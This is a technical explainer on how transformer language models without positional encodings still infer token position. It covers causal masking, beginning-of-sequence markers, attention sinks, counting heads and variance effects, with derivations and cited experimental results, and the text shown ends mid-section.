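# How transformers infer absolute position when no position vector is written to the residual stream

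## Where position enters a transformer, and where it does not

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one vector for each, and revises those vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for translation. Most of today's language models keep only its decoder, the half that predicts each token from the ones before it. A token's absolute position, or index, is its place counted from the start of the input. The first transformers received the index as part of their input, but many later ones are given only the distances between tokens, or nothing about position at all. Researchers can still often work out a token's index from these models' activations (the vectors that the layers compute), but they disagree about how the index gets there.

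### The parts of a layer

A model keeps a running vector for each token. This vector starts as an embedding that the model looks up from the token's identity, and every sublayer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and a layer can use only what the embedding or an earlier layer put there. A model therefore represents a token's index if some part of that token's residual stream varies regularly with the index.

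Attention is the sublayer that moves information between tokens, and it consists of several heads working in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at index $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The score, or logit, between token $i$ and token $j$ is $\ell_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query. The head turns scores into weights with a softmax and adds up the values:

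$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\ell_{ij})}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} \exp(\ell_{im})}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of values, passed through one more matrix $W_O$. Both sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the token it has to predict. Vaswani and colleagues implement the mask by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax.

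The feed-forward sublayer, which follows attention, is a small network with one hidden layer, $\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Both operations treat each token separately and use the same weights at every index, so two tokens with equal residual streams get equal results wherever they are in the sequence. If the input contains no positional information, any that appears later must have come in through attention.

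### What attention does with order

Without a mask, every token attends to the whole sequence. The output at each token is then a weighted average over the same collection of values, and an average does not depend on the order of its terms. Reordering the input therefore reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. This property is called permutation equivariance, meaning that $f(\pi x) = \pi f(x)$ for every permutation $\pi$. A stack of equivariant layers is also equivariant. This is why encoders such as BERT, which have no causal mask, become bag-of-words models without positional encoding, as Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*.

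The causal mask breaks the symmetry. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. If a permutation of the sequence moves a token that the mask hid from a query into the part that the query can see, the query averages over a different set of tokens, and its output changes.

One masked layer still captures little about token order. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, compares the inputs "a b c" and "b a c". In the first layer, "c" averages over the same three values either way, so its output does not depend on which letter came first. The outputs at "a" and "b" do differ between the inputs, because each letter attends only to itself when it comes first and to both letters when it comes second. In the second layer, "c" averages over these outputs, so its own output now depends on the order of the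 first two letters. Irie concludes that a one-layer decoder needs explicit positional encoding and that a deeper one can do without it.

The input "a b a b", with no other token before it, shows the same process within a single text. In a model with no positional encoding, both copies of "a" enter with the same vector, and so do both copies of "b". To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume one head attends equally to every visible token.

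| Index | Token | Visible tokens | First-layer average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | $v_a$ |
| 2 | b | a, b | $\tfrac12 v_a + \tfrac12 v_b$ |
| 3 | a | a, b, a | $\tfrac23 v_a + \tfrac13 v_b$ |
| 4 | b | a, b, a, b | $\tfrac12 v_a + \tfrac12 v_b$ |

After one layer, the two copies of "a" differ because their prefixes contain the letters in different proportions. The two copies of "b" are still identical, because the proportions in their prefixes are the same and a weighted average depends on proportions, not counts. Uneven attention would not distinguish them either, since doubling the number of both letters leaves each letter's share of the attention unchanged.

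The second layer separates the two copies of "b". Its value vectors are $u_1, \dots, u_4$, with $u_2 = u_4$. Under even attention, the first "b" receives $(u_1 + u_2)/2$ and the second receives $(u_1 + 2u_2 + u_3)/4$. These differ by $(u_1 - u_3)/4$, a quarter of the difference that the first layer created between the two copies of "a".

None of this works if every token in the text is the same. In "a a a a", each average is over identical values and returns the same value, so the four tokens stay identical at any depth, with or without the mask. Many models avoid this problem by placing a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every input. With BOS before "a b a b", the two copies of "b" differ after a single layer, because BOS makes up a third of the first one's prefix and a fifth of the second's. Llama 3.2 adds a BOS token automatically and Qwen 2.5 does not, according to *Where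 does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026). In trained models, the first token often also becomes an attention sink, which means it receives a large share of attention whatever its content. Ruscio and colleagues found a head in Qwen-2.5-3B that gave nearly all of its attention, on average, to the first token, even though that token was an ordinary word.

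### Adding a vector or turning one

Vaswani and colleagues gave each index $i$ its own vector $p_i$, added it to the token embedding at that index, and fed the sum into the first layer. They built these vectors from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, and found that vectors learned in training gave nearly identical results. Models such as GPT-3 use a learned table of vectors, which has no entry for an index beyond the training length. In all these models, the index is in the residual stream before any layer runs, so its presence there needs no explanation.

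Other schemes leave the residual stream alone and act on the attention scores. T5 adds a learned number that depends on the distance between two tokens, and ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with that distance. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, has become the usual choice in open models, and it works by rotation. A head splits its query and key into pairs of components and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At index $m$ it turns pair number $p$ through the angle $m\theta_p$, where $\theta_p$ is large for the first pairs and tiny for the last. Let $R(m)$ stand for all these rotations together. Turning back through $m$ steps and forward through $n$ steps is the same as turning through the difference, so $R(m)^\top R(n) = R(n-m)$, and therefore

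$$\big(R(m)\,q\big) \cdot \big(R(n)\,k\big) = q^\top R(n-m)\, k .$$

A query at index 50 and a key at index 47 get the same score as the same query at index 1,050 and the same key at index 1,047. This equality assumes that the unrotated query $q$ and key $k$ are the same at both pairs of positions. If the residual stream already varies with the index, $q$ and $k$ vary too, and the score can depend on absolute position.

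RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values, which *Translution* (2025) defines as plain projections of the token vectors. The rotation therefore changes how much each earlier token contributes to the average, but not what it contributes. The head uses the rotated queries and keys only to compute its weights and does not add them to the residual stream. The input "a a a a", with no BOS token, therefore stays as uniform under RoPE as it was with no encoding, because the weights now vary with distance but the values they multiply are all the same.

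Kazemnejad and colleagues use "NoPE" to mean a decoder with no positional encoding; some other papers write "NoPos". In both NoPE and RoPE models, a word enters the first layer with the same vector at index 50 as at index 100. Even so, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, recovered approximate indices from the middle layers of a NoPE model, and Ruscio and colleagues find traces of absolute position in the attention of RoPE models.

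### Order, distance and index

"Positional information" can mean order, distance or index, and confusing them leads to mistaken arguments. Order is which of two tokens comes earlier, distance is how many places apart they are, and an index is a token's place counted from the start. In "a b a b", the two "a" tokens have indices 1 and 3, so the one at index 1 comes earlier and their distance is 2.

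A model can subtract two token indices to get the distance between them, and it can get a token's index from the distance back to the first token if it can recognise that token as the first. Order alone gives neither number. Irie considers positional encoding dispensable once a model can tell a sequence from its permutations, but a decoder could do that without having a usable count of the tokens before a given one. Likewise, if a model's predictions collapse when its input is shuffled, the model depends on order, but this doesn't establish that it holds an index.

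By 2019, researchers had most of the evidence that a decoder can infer position without encodings. Tsai and colleagues trained a decoder on Wikipedia text with no encoding and reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 30.92, against 30.97 with the original sinusoidal vectors, although a better way of encoding position lowered it to 24.28. For translation, removing the encodings from only the decoder's self-attention barely lowered the BLEU score (34.49 against 34.71, where higher is better), while removing them everywhere cut it to 14.47. In *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers*, Irie, Zeyer and colleagues (2019) trained deep decoders on text from books and found that removing the sinusoidal vectors improved perplexity from 66.1 to 63.4 with 12 layers and from 57.7 to 56.8 with 42. They suggested that the growing amount of visible context serves as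 a positional signal, and noticed that the second and third layers spread their attention roughly evenly over that context. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) also noted that masked attention is not permutation equivariant. Few people outside speech recognition seem to have noticed this work. Most still held the view in the 2017 transformer paper that a model with no recurrence and no convolution needs order information added to it, and Haviv and colleagues described their 2022 result as "contrary to popular belief". Irie later complained that newcomers had credited the finding to 2022 and forgotten the earlier work.

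### How to look for an index

Researchers mainly look for position information with a probe, a small classifier or regression model that they train on frozen activations to predict some property, here the token's index. A linear probe uses weighted sums of the activation's components. It either computes one sum that gives the index directly or, as in logistic regression, computes one sum for each possible index and predicts the index with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer; Haviv and colleagues used a two-layer network with ReLU units. The usual score is the average distance between the predicted and true index. On inputs of 1,024 tokens, always predicting the middle index gives an average error of about 256, so a probe with an error near 256 does no better than ignoring the activations.

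We learn more about the model when a linear probe succeeds than when a nonlinear one does. Heads read the residual stream through linear maps, so a later head could in principle extract whatever a linear probe can. A nonlinear probe may recover a position index that is not linearly decodable, and may do part of the computation itself. Neither kind of probe can show that the model uses the recovered information.

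The other instrument is an average. Take $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each and let $h_{c,t}$ be the activation at index $t$ of text $c$ in some layer. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, define

$$\mathrm{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{c,t} .$$

The positional vector is the average activation at one index and layer across texts, here with the overall mean removed. The words at index $t$ change from text to text, so their effects tend to cancel in the average. Song and Zhong compared the size of this positional part with that of the activations as a whole, averaging over layers. On the same web text, the ratio was 0.84 in GPT-2, which adds learned position vectors to its input, 0.30 in BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, and 0.14 in Llama 2, which uses RoPE.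 The positional part is therefore much smaller, but still present, in the two models that add no position vectors to their input.

Some differences between positional vectors could come from the texts. If the samples tend to open with titles or capital letters, the average at index 1 will differ from the rest even if the model does not track position. As a control, Song and Zhong fed BLOOM random tokens, and the positional vectors still traced the same kind of smooth, low-dimensional curve. Averaging also misses any effect of position that leaves the mean unchanged. If activations at later indices scattered less widely around the same mean, every positional vector would be zero and a linear probe would find almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe could infer the index from the amount of scatter.

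## Reading position from the share of attention given to a first token

A probe can recover a token's index without showing how the model computed it. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the model counts the tokens visible at each position. The causal mask lets the token at index $n$ attend to exactly $n$ tokens, including itself, so a model that can estimate this number can infer the index. In an encoder without a causal mask, the number of visible tokens is the same everywhere and carries no information about position. To test whether such a model would struggle without positional encoding, they trained an encoder built like RoBERTa-large to fill in hidden words in 128-token stretches of the Pile, a large collection of English text. Its perplexity was 147.18 without positional encoding and 4.06 with learned position vectors. This result is consistent with the conjecture, but also with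 any other account in which position information comes from the mask.

Attention is also poorly suited to counting, because the weights sum to one however many tokens there are. A head can still count tokens by using one recognisable token as a marker, because the marker's share of attention shrinks as more tokens are attended to.

### One head and one feed-forward layer

Kazemnejad and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They prove that the first layer of a NoPE decoder can compute every token's index, provided that the input begins with a BOS token. The proof sets the weights of a single head by hand and needs only three components of the residual stream:

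1. The embedding puts a 1 in the first component of every token's vector. The second component is 1 for BOS and 0 for every other token, and the third is 0 for all of them.
2. The key matrix copies the first component into every entry of the key, so all keys are the same vector of ones. A query then gets the same score with every key, whatever the query contains.
3. Equal scores give equal weights. The token at index $n$ therefore gives a weight of $1/n$ to each of the $n$ tokens it can see.
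4. The value matrix copies the second component, which makes the value 1 on BOS and 0 elsewhere. The head's output is $\tfrac1n(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \tfrac1n$, and the output matrix writes it to the third component.

The feed-forward layer still has to turn $1/n$ into $n$. Here Kazemnejad and colleagues rely on a general result, that a wide enough network of ReLU units can represent the function, but it is easy to write down a network that does the job for every index up to a chosen limit $N$:

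$$f(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} 2k \,\max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{k} - x\right).$$

When $x = 1/n$, only the first $n-1$ hidden units are active, and unit $k$ contributes $2 - 2k/n$. These contributions add up to $n-1$, and adding the constant 1 gives $f(1/n) = n$. At index 10, for example, nine units contribute 1.8, 1.6 and so on down to 0.2. Their sum is 9, so the output is 10.

| Index $n$ | Tokens besides BOS | Head's output $1/n$ | Drop from index $n-1$ | Active units | Feed-forward output |
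|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99 | 100 |

Layer normalisation between the two sublayers would rescale the signal, but Kazemnejad and colleagues cite earlier work on how to bypass it. The construction also works with RoPE, although they state it for NoPE. The query can be anything, including zero, and a zero vector stays zero when the head rotates it. All scores are then zero, so the head attends evenly, as before.

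The count depends on the BOS token. Kazemnejad and colleagues do not consider this much of a restriction, because people often begin a prompt with instructions that can serve the same purpose. *StableMask* (2024) contains a similar theorem for a decoder with a modified causal mask, which can recover the index in its first layer without a BOS token.

### From an index to a distance

Kazemnejad and colleagues' second theorem builds relative position out of the recovered index. Suppose that the residual stream of every token contains the constant 1 in one component and the token's index in another, and that no later layer overwrites them. A head in any later layer can then form a query that begins $(1, -n)$ and a key that begins $(m, 1)$. Their product is

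$$q_n \cdot k_m = m - n + (\text{content}) = -(n - m) + (\text{content}),$$

where the content term comes from the remaining components. A query at index 100 and a key at index 97 get a positional term of −3, and so do a query at index 10 and a key at index 7. This is the same kind of penalty that ALiBi builds in. If the first layer writes some other function of the index instead of the index itself, later heads can depend on distance in more complicated ways.

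A head whose scores depend only on distance may therefore compute that distance from two absolute indices. This matters for interpreting trained NoPE models because Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the attention patterns of these models are closest to those of T5, which uses distance-based encoding.

### Counting heads

A head does not have to share its attention among all the tokens it can see. If it gives equal scores to the marker and to the members of some class of tokens, and very low scores to everything else, the marker's share is

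$$s = \frac{1}{1 + c},$$

where $c$ is the number of visible tokens in the class. Take the input "a b a b" with BOS in front of it, and a head that attends to BOS and to the letter "a". BOS gets a share of 1/2 at the first "b" and 1/3 at the second, so the head counts the "a" tokens so far. If the class contains every token except the marker, then $c = n - 1$ and the share is $1/n$, which is the head in Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof. *Contextual Counting* (2024) uses the same idea on strings of digits divided into regions: attending to every earlier token gives their number, and attending only to the 1s gives the number of 1s. It also proves that a single causal layer without positional encoding can work out where a token stands relative to the regions, for any number of regions and any length.

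The marker is essential because it occurs only once. A layer that only averages captures proportions, not counts, as the example "a b a b" showed. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) makes the same point with a sequence written twice in a row, and *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) does so with the strings "10" and "1100". A marker removes the ambiguity because doubling the rest of the text does not double the marker.

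The head may also favour the marker. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) describes a construction in which the start token gets a score of $a$ and every other token a score of 0. After $i$ further tokens, the start token's share and the combined share of the rest are in the ratio $e^a : i$. The head writes the two shares to two components, which together point in the direction

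$$(\cos\phi,\ \sin\phi), \qquad \phi = \arctan\!\left(\frac{i}{e^{a}}\right).$$

The angle grows with the index. Rescaling both components by the same factor leaves it unchanged, which makes it a convenient signal in a network that repeatedly normalises its vectors. The constant $a$ sets the range of positions over which the signal varies most. The start token loses half of the attention after one further token when $e^a = 1$, and after a hundred when $e^a = 100$. A trained attention sink could therefore mark position even though its share is far above $1/n$.

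### Counting characters since the last line break

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of such counting in a trained language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, predicts line breaks. To predict the next break in text with a fixed line width, a model must track how many characters the current line already contains, a number that is not included in the tokens. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose, inserted new ones at widths between 15 and 150 characters, and found that the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

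A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The average activations for the 150 possible counts lie along a twisted curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The model also uses this curve. Removing those six dimensions greatly changed its predictions only where the next token was a line break, and substituting another count's average activation for the true count's changed where the model broke the line.

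Several attention heads build the count together. Each of the important heads in the first layer attends to the last line break for $s$ tokens, then spreads its attention over up to $r$ recent tokens. Tokens in this text average about four characters. While the head attends to the line break, its output favours a count of about $4s$ characters, and once the line break gets no attention, its output favours about $4(s + r)$. For example, a head with $s = 5$ and $r = 10$ would shift from 20 characters to 60. The output also includes a correction for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The heads have different values of $s$ and $r$, so together they cover the whole line. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

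As in the theoretical construction, the count depends on how much attention a marker gets, but the marker's share is not exactly $1/(1+c)$. A head that simply favours the marker doesn't match what Gurnee and colleagues found either. By the formula above, the marker's share falls from 90% to 10% only as the number of other tokens grows 81-fold, which is much too gradual for heads that stop attending to the line break within a limited window. The heads in Haiku probably also depend on distance, which a positional encoding could provide.

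Gurnee and colleagues disrupted the count by adding a second marker that the heads attend to. The string "@@" is a delimiter in listings of changes to code, where some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to "@@" instead. When the researchers inserted it into ordinary wrapped text, these heads divided their attention between "@@" and the previous line break, and the model became worse at predicting the next one. They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and the size of the drop correlated with how much attention the string drew away from the previous line break in the counting heads.

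T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in models with public weights. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents to 150 characters and fitted a linear probe to every layer.

| Model | Highest $R^2$ for characters since the line break | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 | 5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.791 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.744 | 3 |
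| Pythia-410m | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 6 |

The count is present in most of these models, though it is less accurate than in Haiku and usually appears in somewhat later layers. Pythia-410m put 63.8% of the line breaks in the right place and the much larger GPT-2-XL only 19.7%, so model size does not explain the differences. T-Tech attributes them mainly to the formatting of the training text. GPT-2 came last even though its input includes every token's index, so having an index does not by itself give a model this count. T-Tech presents only correlational evidence and did not trace the heads that do the counting.

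A transformer can learn such a count from scratch. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks at one fixed width and found that the curve of character counts emerged abruptly, just as the predictions became accurate. Removing the relevant dimensions had no effect early in training and did increasing harm as the curve formed.

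These studies all concern counting characters from a line break. None traced a head that counts tokens from the start of the input, and the open models all have positional encodings. The studies make it plausible that a trained NoPE model counts from its first token, but they don't show that it does.

### Identical tokens with no marker

If the count depends on a marker, the model should be unable to count positions in a text without one. The input "a a a a" was an extreme case, because without a BOS its tokens have identical representations at every layer. By induction, the same holds for any number of copies in a model whose positional encoding, if it has one, acts only on attention scores (as RoPE, ALiBi and T5's scheme do).

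The tokens' residual streams are equal at the start because they all come from the same embedding. Suppose that they all equal some vector $x$ at a given layer. Every value is then the same vector $v = W_V x$, and the head's output at index $i$ is

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij}\, v = W_O\, v \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij} = W_O\, v .$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ can depend on $i$ and $j in any way, because only their sum affects the result, and that sum is always 1. Feed-forward layers and layer normalisation map equal vectors to equal vectors, so the streams remain equal at every later layer. The model therefore makes the same prediction after three copies of the token as after three thousand, and no probe can distinguish the copies.

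In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) proved this for any opening run of identical tokens, since the mask hides whatever follows the run. They also measured what happens to the attention sink, using the percentage of heads in which the first token receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average in sequences of 64 tokens.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
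|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 |

When all the tokens are the same, the three RoPE models lose the attention sink completely. GPT2-XL mostly keeps it, because its learned position vectors already make the first token different at the input. In the RoPE models, every copy of the token acquires the unusually large activations that normally only the first token has, and the copies split the attention. In a NoPE model, the split would be exactly even, so the first token's average share over 64 queries would be about 0.07, well below the threshold.

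The column for random tokens shows that these models treat the first token specially whatever it is, so even an ordinary word can become a marker. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens because the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value, whereas later tokens receive a mixture of values. To test this, they forced the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. The share of heads with a sink at that token rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) also traces the difference to the first attention layer. It finds that the first token and later tokens are already linearly separable after that layer, and that a small set of neurons then produces the first token's large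 activations.

A model without BOS therefore seems to need one layer to create its marker before another can count from it. Its position estimates should also be wrong when a text opens with a repeated token. Kiya and colleagues inserted a single different token near the start of sequences that otherwise repeated one token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the identical tokens before the inserted one all had large activations and attracted attention, while those after it did not. With $k$ identical tokens at the start, a head that attends evenly would give them a combined share of $k/n$, and a feed-forward layer calibrated for a single marker would turn this into $n/k$. The tenth token in a text that begins with the same word twice would then appear to be the fifth. In three of the five models tested, including Llama-3.2-3B, inserting one different token reliably restored the sink. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1b,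 the effect was weaker and depended on which tokens they chose.

A sink may serve a purpose other than counting tokens, however. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, and they regard the sink as a place to put surplus attention without affecting the output. A head could still convey the count, because the other tokens contribute more as the sink's share falls. But the presence of a sink is not evidence that any later layer uses the count.

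### What a signal of 1/n can support

Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, so training could find them, but they say it isn't clear which mechanism training does find. Some of their experiments look like evidence of counting, but the task can be solved without it. In two versions of a copying task, the model only had to produce the right number of tokens, regardless of which tokens were in the input. NoPE models trained on inputs of up to 20 tokens did well when tested on inputs of up to 40. A model can solve this task by stopping when the output is as long as the input. It can detect this from the proportion of output to input, which averaging preserves without a count.

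The second difficulty is that the network $f$ above is exact only up to index $N$ and underestimates every later index. If $N = 100$, the token at index 200 gets a reading of 149.5, and the reading never reaches 199 for any token. Other weights can extend the range but can't make it unlimited. A feed-forward network of fixed size is a continuous function, so as $1/n$ approaches zero its output approaches a fixed number, while the true index keeps growing. Within a limited range, ten hidden units that bend at 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/512 are enough to estimate every index up to 1,024 with an error of at most 12.5%.

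Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, argue that $1/n$ is a weaker signal than a separate position vector for each index, even where the network can invert it. Many tasks require a head to attend to the token immediately before the current one. If the head works directly from $1/n$, it has to tell index $n-1$ from index $n-2$, and the signals at these two places differ by $1/((n-1)(n-2))$. To give the nearer token a score that is higher by 5, the head must multiply this difference by 360 when $n = 10$ and by about 48,500 when $n = 100$. Inverting the signal first moves the burden elsewhere, because the number of hidden units in the inverting network has to grow with the length of the context. (Limited numerical precision makes the small differences harder still to use.)

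They tested this on a family of copying tasks. The input consists of tokens that are all different, and the model has to output every one of them, every second one or every third one. The natural solution is a head that attends one, two or three places back. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and searched much more widely for good settings for the NoPE models than for those with learned position vectors. The NoPE models' accuracy was as follows:

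| Task | Up to 50 tokens | 51–100 | 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every token | 1.000 | 0.770 | 0.044 |
| Copy every second token | 0.999 | 0.232 | 0.000 |
| Copy every third token | 1.000 | 0.116 | 0.000 |

The models with learned vectors scored at least 0.977 throughout. They had an advantage because Huang and colleagues placed the training examples at random offsets, so every position vector occurred in training. For the NoPE models, the longer sequences and the smaller marker shares that come with them appeared only in the test. Up to 50 tokens, the NoPE models solved all three tasks almost perfectly. Whatever positional signal they had learned was precise enough at the training lengths but became unreliable not far beyond them.

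## Reading position from the effects of averaging over earlier tokens

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* that a decoder can infer position without a recognisable marker token to count from. A head that attends evenly outputs the average of the values it can see. An average over many unrelated vectors is shorter than an average over a few, because more of their differences cancel, so the output shrinks as the index grows, even in an untrained network. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, start from the same averaging but look at the outputs' directions instead of their lengths. Neighbouring tokens average over almost the same prefix, so their outputs point in almost the same direction.

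### How averaging shrinks the output

Chi and colleagues analyse the first attention layer of a NoPE decoder with random weights. They draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and they draw every component of the $d$-dimensional input vectors in the same way. The variance of the output follows in four steps:

1. Layer normalisation rescales each input vector so that its components have a variance of about 1.
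2. Each component of a value vector is a sum of $d$ products, one weight times one input component. Each product has variance $\sigma^2$, so the sum has variance $d\sigma^2$.
3. The attention scores are small, so the weights are nearly equal and the token at index $m$ receives the average of $m$ values. These are independent, and averaging them divides the variance by $m$.
4. The output matrix forms new sums of $d$ products, which multiplies the variance by $d\sigma^2$ once more.

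Each component of the attention output $o_m$ therefore has mean zero and variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(o_m) = \frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m} .$$

With $d = 768$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, which Chi and colleagues take from GPT, the variance is about 0.094 at the first token and 0.00018 at the 512th. A model has only one vector per token and can't compare outputs across many texts, but the spread among the vector's 768 components is a fair estimate of the variance.

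The third step requires small scores. Chi and colleagues give the variance of the scaled scores as $d^2\sigma^4/H$, which is 0.0079 with $H = 12$ heads. This looks too small by a factor of $H$, because each component of a query or key sums over all $d$ inputs, not $d/H$ of them. A direct calculation gives $d^2\sigma^4$, or about 0.094. The attention weights then typically differ from an equal share by around 30%, not 9%. The difference matters little, because weights this uneven raise the output variance by only about a tenth, and the variance still falls with $m$. In Chi and colleagues' simulations, the variance still fell with position with $\sigma$ ten times larger.

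The argument also applies to RoPE models, at least before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, points out that random queries and keys have no preferred direction, so rotating them doesn't change the distribution of their scores. Chowdhury measured how strongly each input position influences the last token in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer RoPE model, and found almost the same profile with the rotation switched off (rank correlation 0.99). Without a causal mask, the variance would be the same at every index, $d^2\sigma^4/L$ for an input of length $L$.

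### What layer normalisation leaves

This signal survives layer normalisation because the residual connection first adds the attention output to the token's embedding, whose variance is $\sigma^2 = 0.0004$ at every index. Normalising the sum fixes its total variance, but the proportions of the two parts can still vary with position. Normalising the attention output alone would erase the signal, since every vector would then have the same spread.

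| Index $m$ | Variance of attention output | Variance of embedding | Attention's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0944 | 0.0004 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.0094 | 0.0004 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.00094 | 0.0004 | 70% |
| 236 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 50% |
| 512 | 0.00018 | 0.0004 | 32% |

After normalisation, an early token's vector is almost all attention output, and a late token's vector is mostly its own embedding. A later layer still has to tell the two parts apart. It can do this because the value and output matrices are fixed once drawn, and they amplify some components more than others. Let $g_j$ be the amplification of component $j$ relative to the average. The normalised variance of that component, in a slightly rearranged form of the lemma that Chi and colleagues prove, is

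$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + g_j\, d^2\sigma^4}{m\sigma^2 + d^2\sigma^4} .$$

The variance of a component with $g_j = 1.1$ falls from 1.10 at the first token to 1.03 at the 512th, while that of a component with $g_j = 0.9$ rises from 0.90 to 0.97. Only a component with exactly average amplification gives no information about position. These differences are small, but a network can combine hundreds of components.

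Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, saw something similar in small trained models. They applied layer normalisation to the attention output, with no residual connection in between, and tested the models on inputs up to a thousand times longer than those in training. The spread of components within each vector became much steadier, but the variance of individual components over many inputs still fell as the inputs grew longer.

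### From random vectors to trained models

To separate the architecture's effect from anything learned, Chi and colleagues froze a randomly initialised 12-layer NoPE decoder and trained only a probe on its activations, a two-layer classifier with a ReLU in between. They fed the decoder 512 random vectors at a time instead of word embeddings, so that the probe could not memorise particular sequences. Averaged over five random seeds, the probe's error was below the guessing baseline of 128 and fell as the number of layers grew. They suggest that probes on the lower layers do worse because the tiny variances there make them hard to train.

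This is the clearest evidence that position can emerge without a marker. Random vectors contain no BOS token or typical opening words, so the information has to come from the mask and the averaging. The nonlinear probe is important because every first-layer activation has mean zero at every position, and only the variance changes with position. However, the experiment does not show that the probe relied on variance, since it could have used any other trace of position in the vectors.

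Chi and colleagues also pretrained a NoPE decoder with 162 million parameters on web text, using inputs of 512 tokens. In its lowest layer, attention remained close to uniform and the variance fell with position, much as the theory predicts. The higher layers departed from both patterns. They suggest that the higher layers rely more on meaning than on position, and that the lower layers change less during training because they are further from the loss.

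Li and colleagues found the same decline in Llama-3.2-1B, a much more widely used model that has RoPE. They measured the standard deviation of one component of the first layer's attention output over 100 inputs of each length $N$. With random tokens and the positional encoding removed, the standard deviation fell roughly as $N^{-0.5}$, which corresponds to the $1/m$ law for the variance. It still fell clearly when they restored the encoding, and when they used real sentences. Because they measured variation across texts, the decline shows that the outputs cluster more tightly around a common mean as the inputs get longer, though that mean need not be zero.

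### Repeated words and selective heads

Real text breaks the assumptions in two obvious ways, since words recur and trained heads have preferences. One formula covers both. Suppose that each distinct token $w$ has an independent value vector with mean zero, and let $A_w$ be the total attention that a head gives to all visible copies of $w$. The output is $\sum_w A_w v_w$, so its variance, as a fraction of the variance of a single value, is

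$$R = \sum_w A_w^2 .$$

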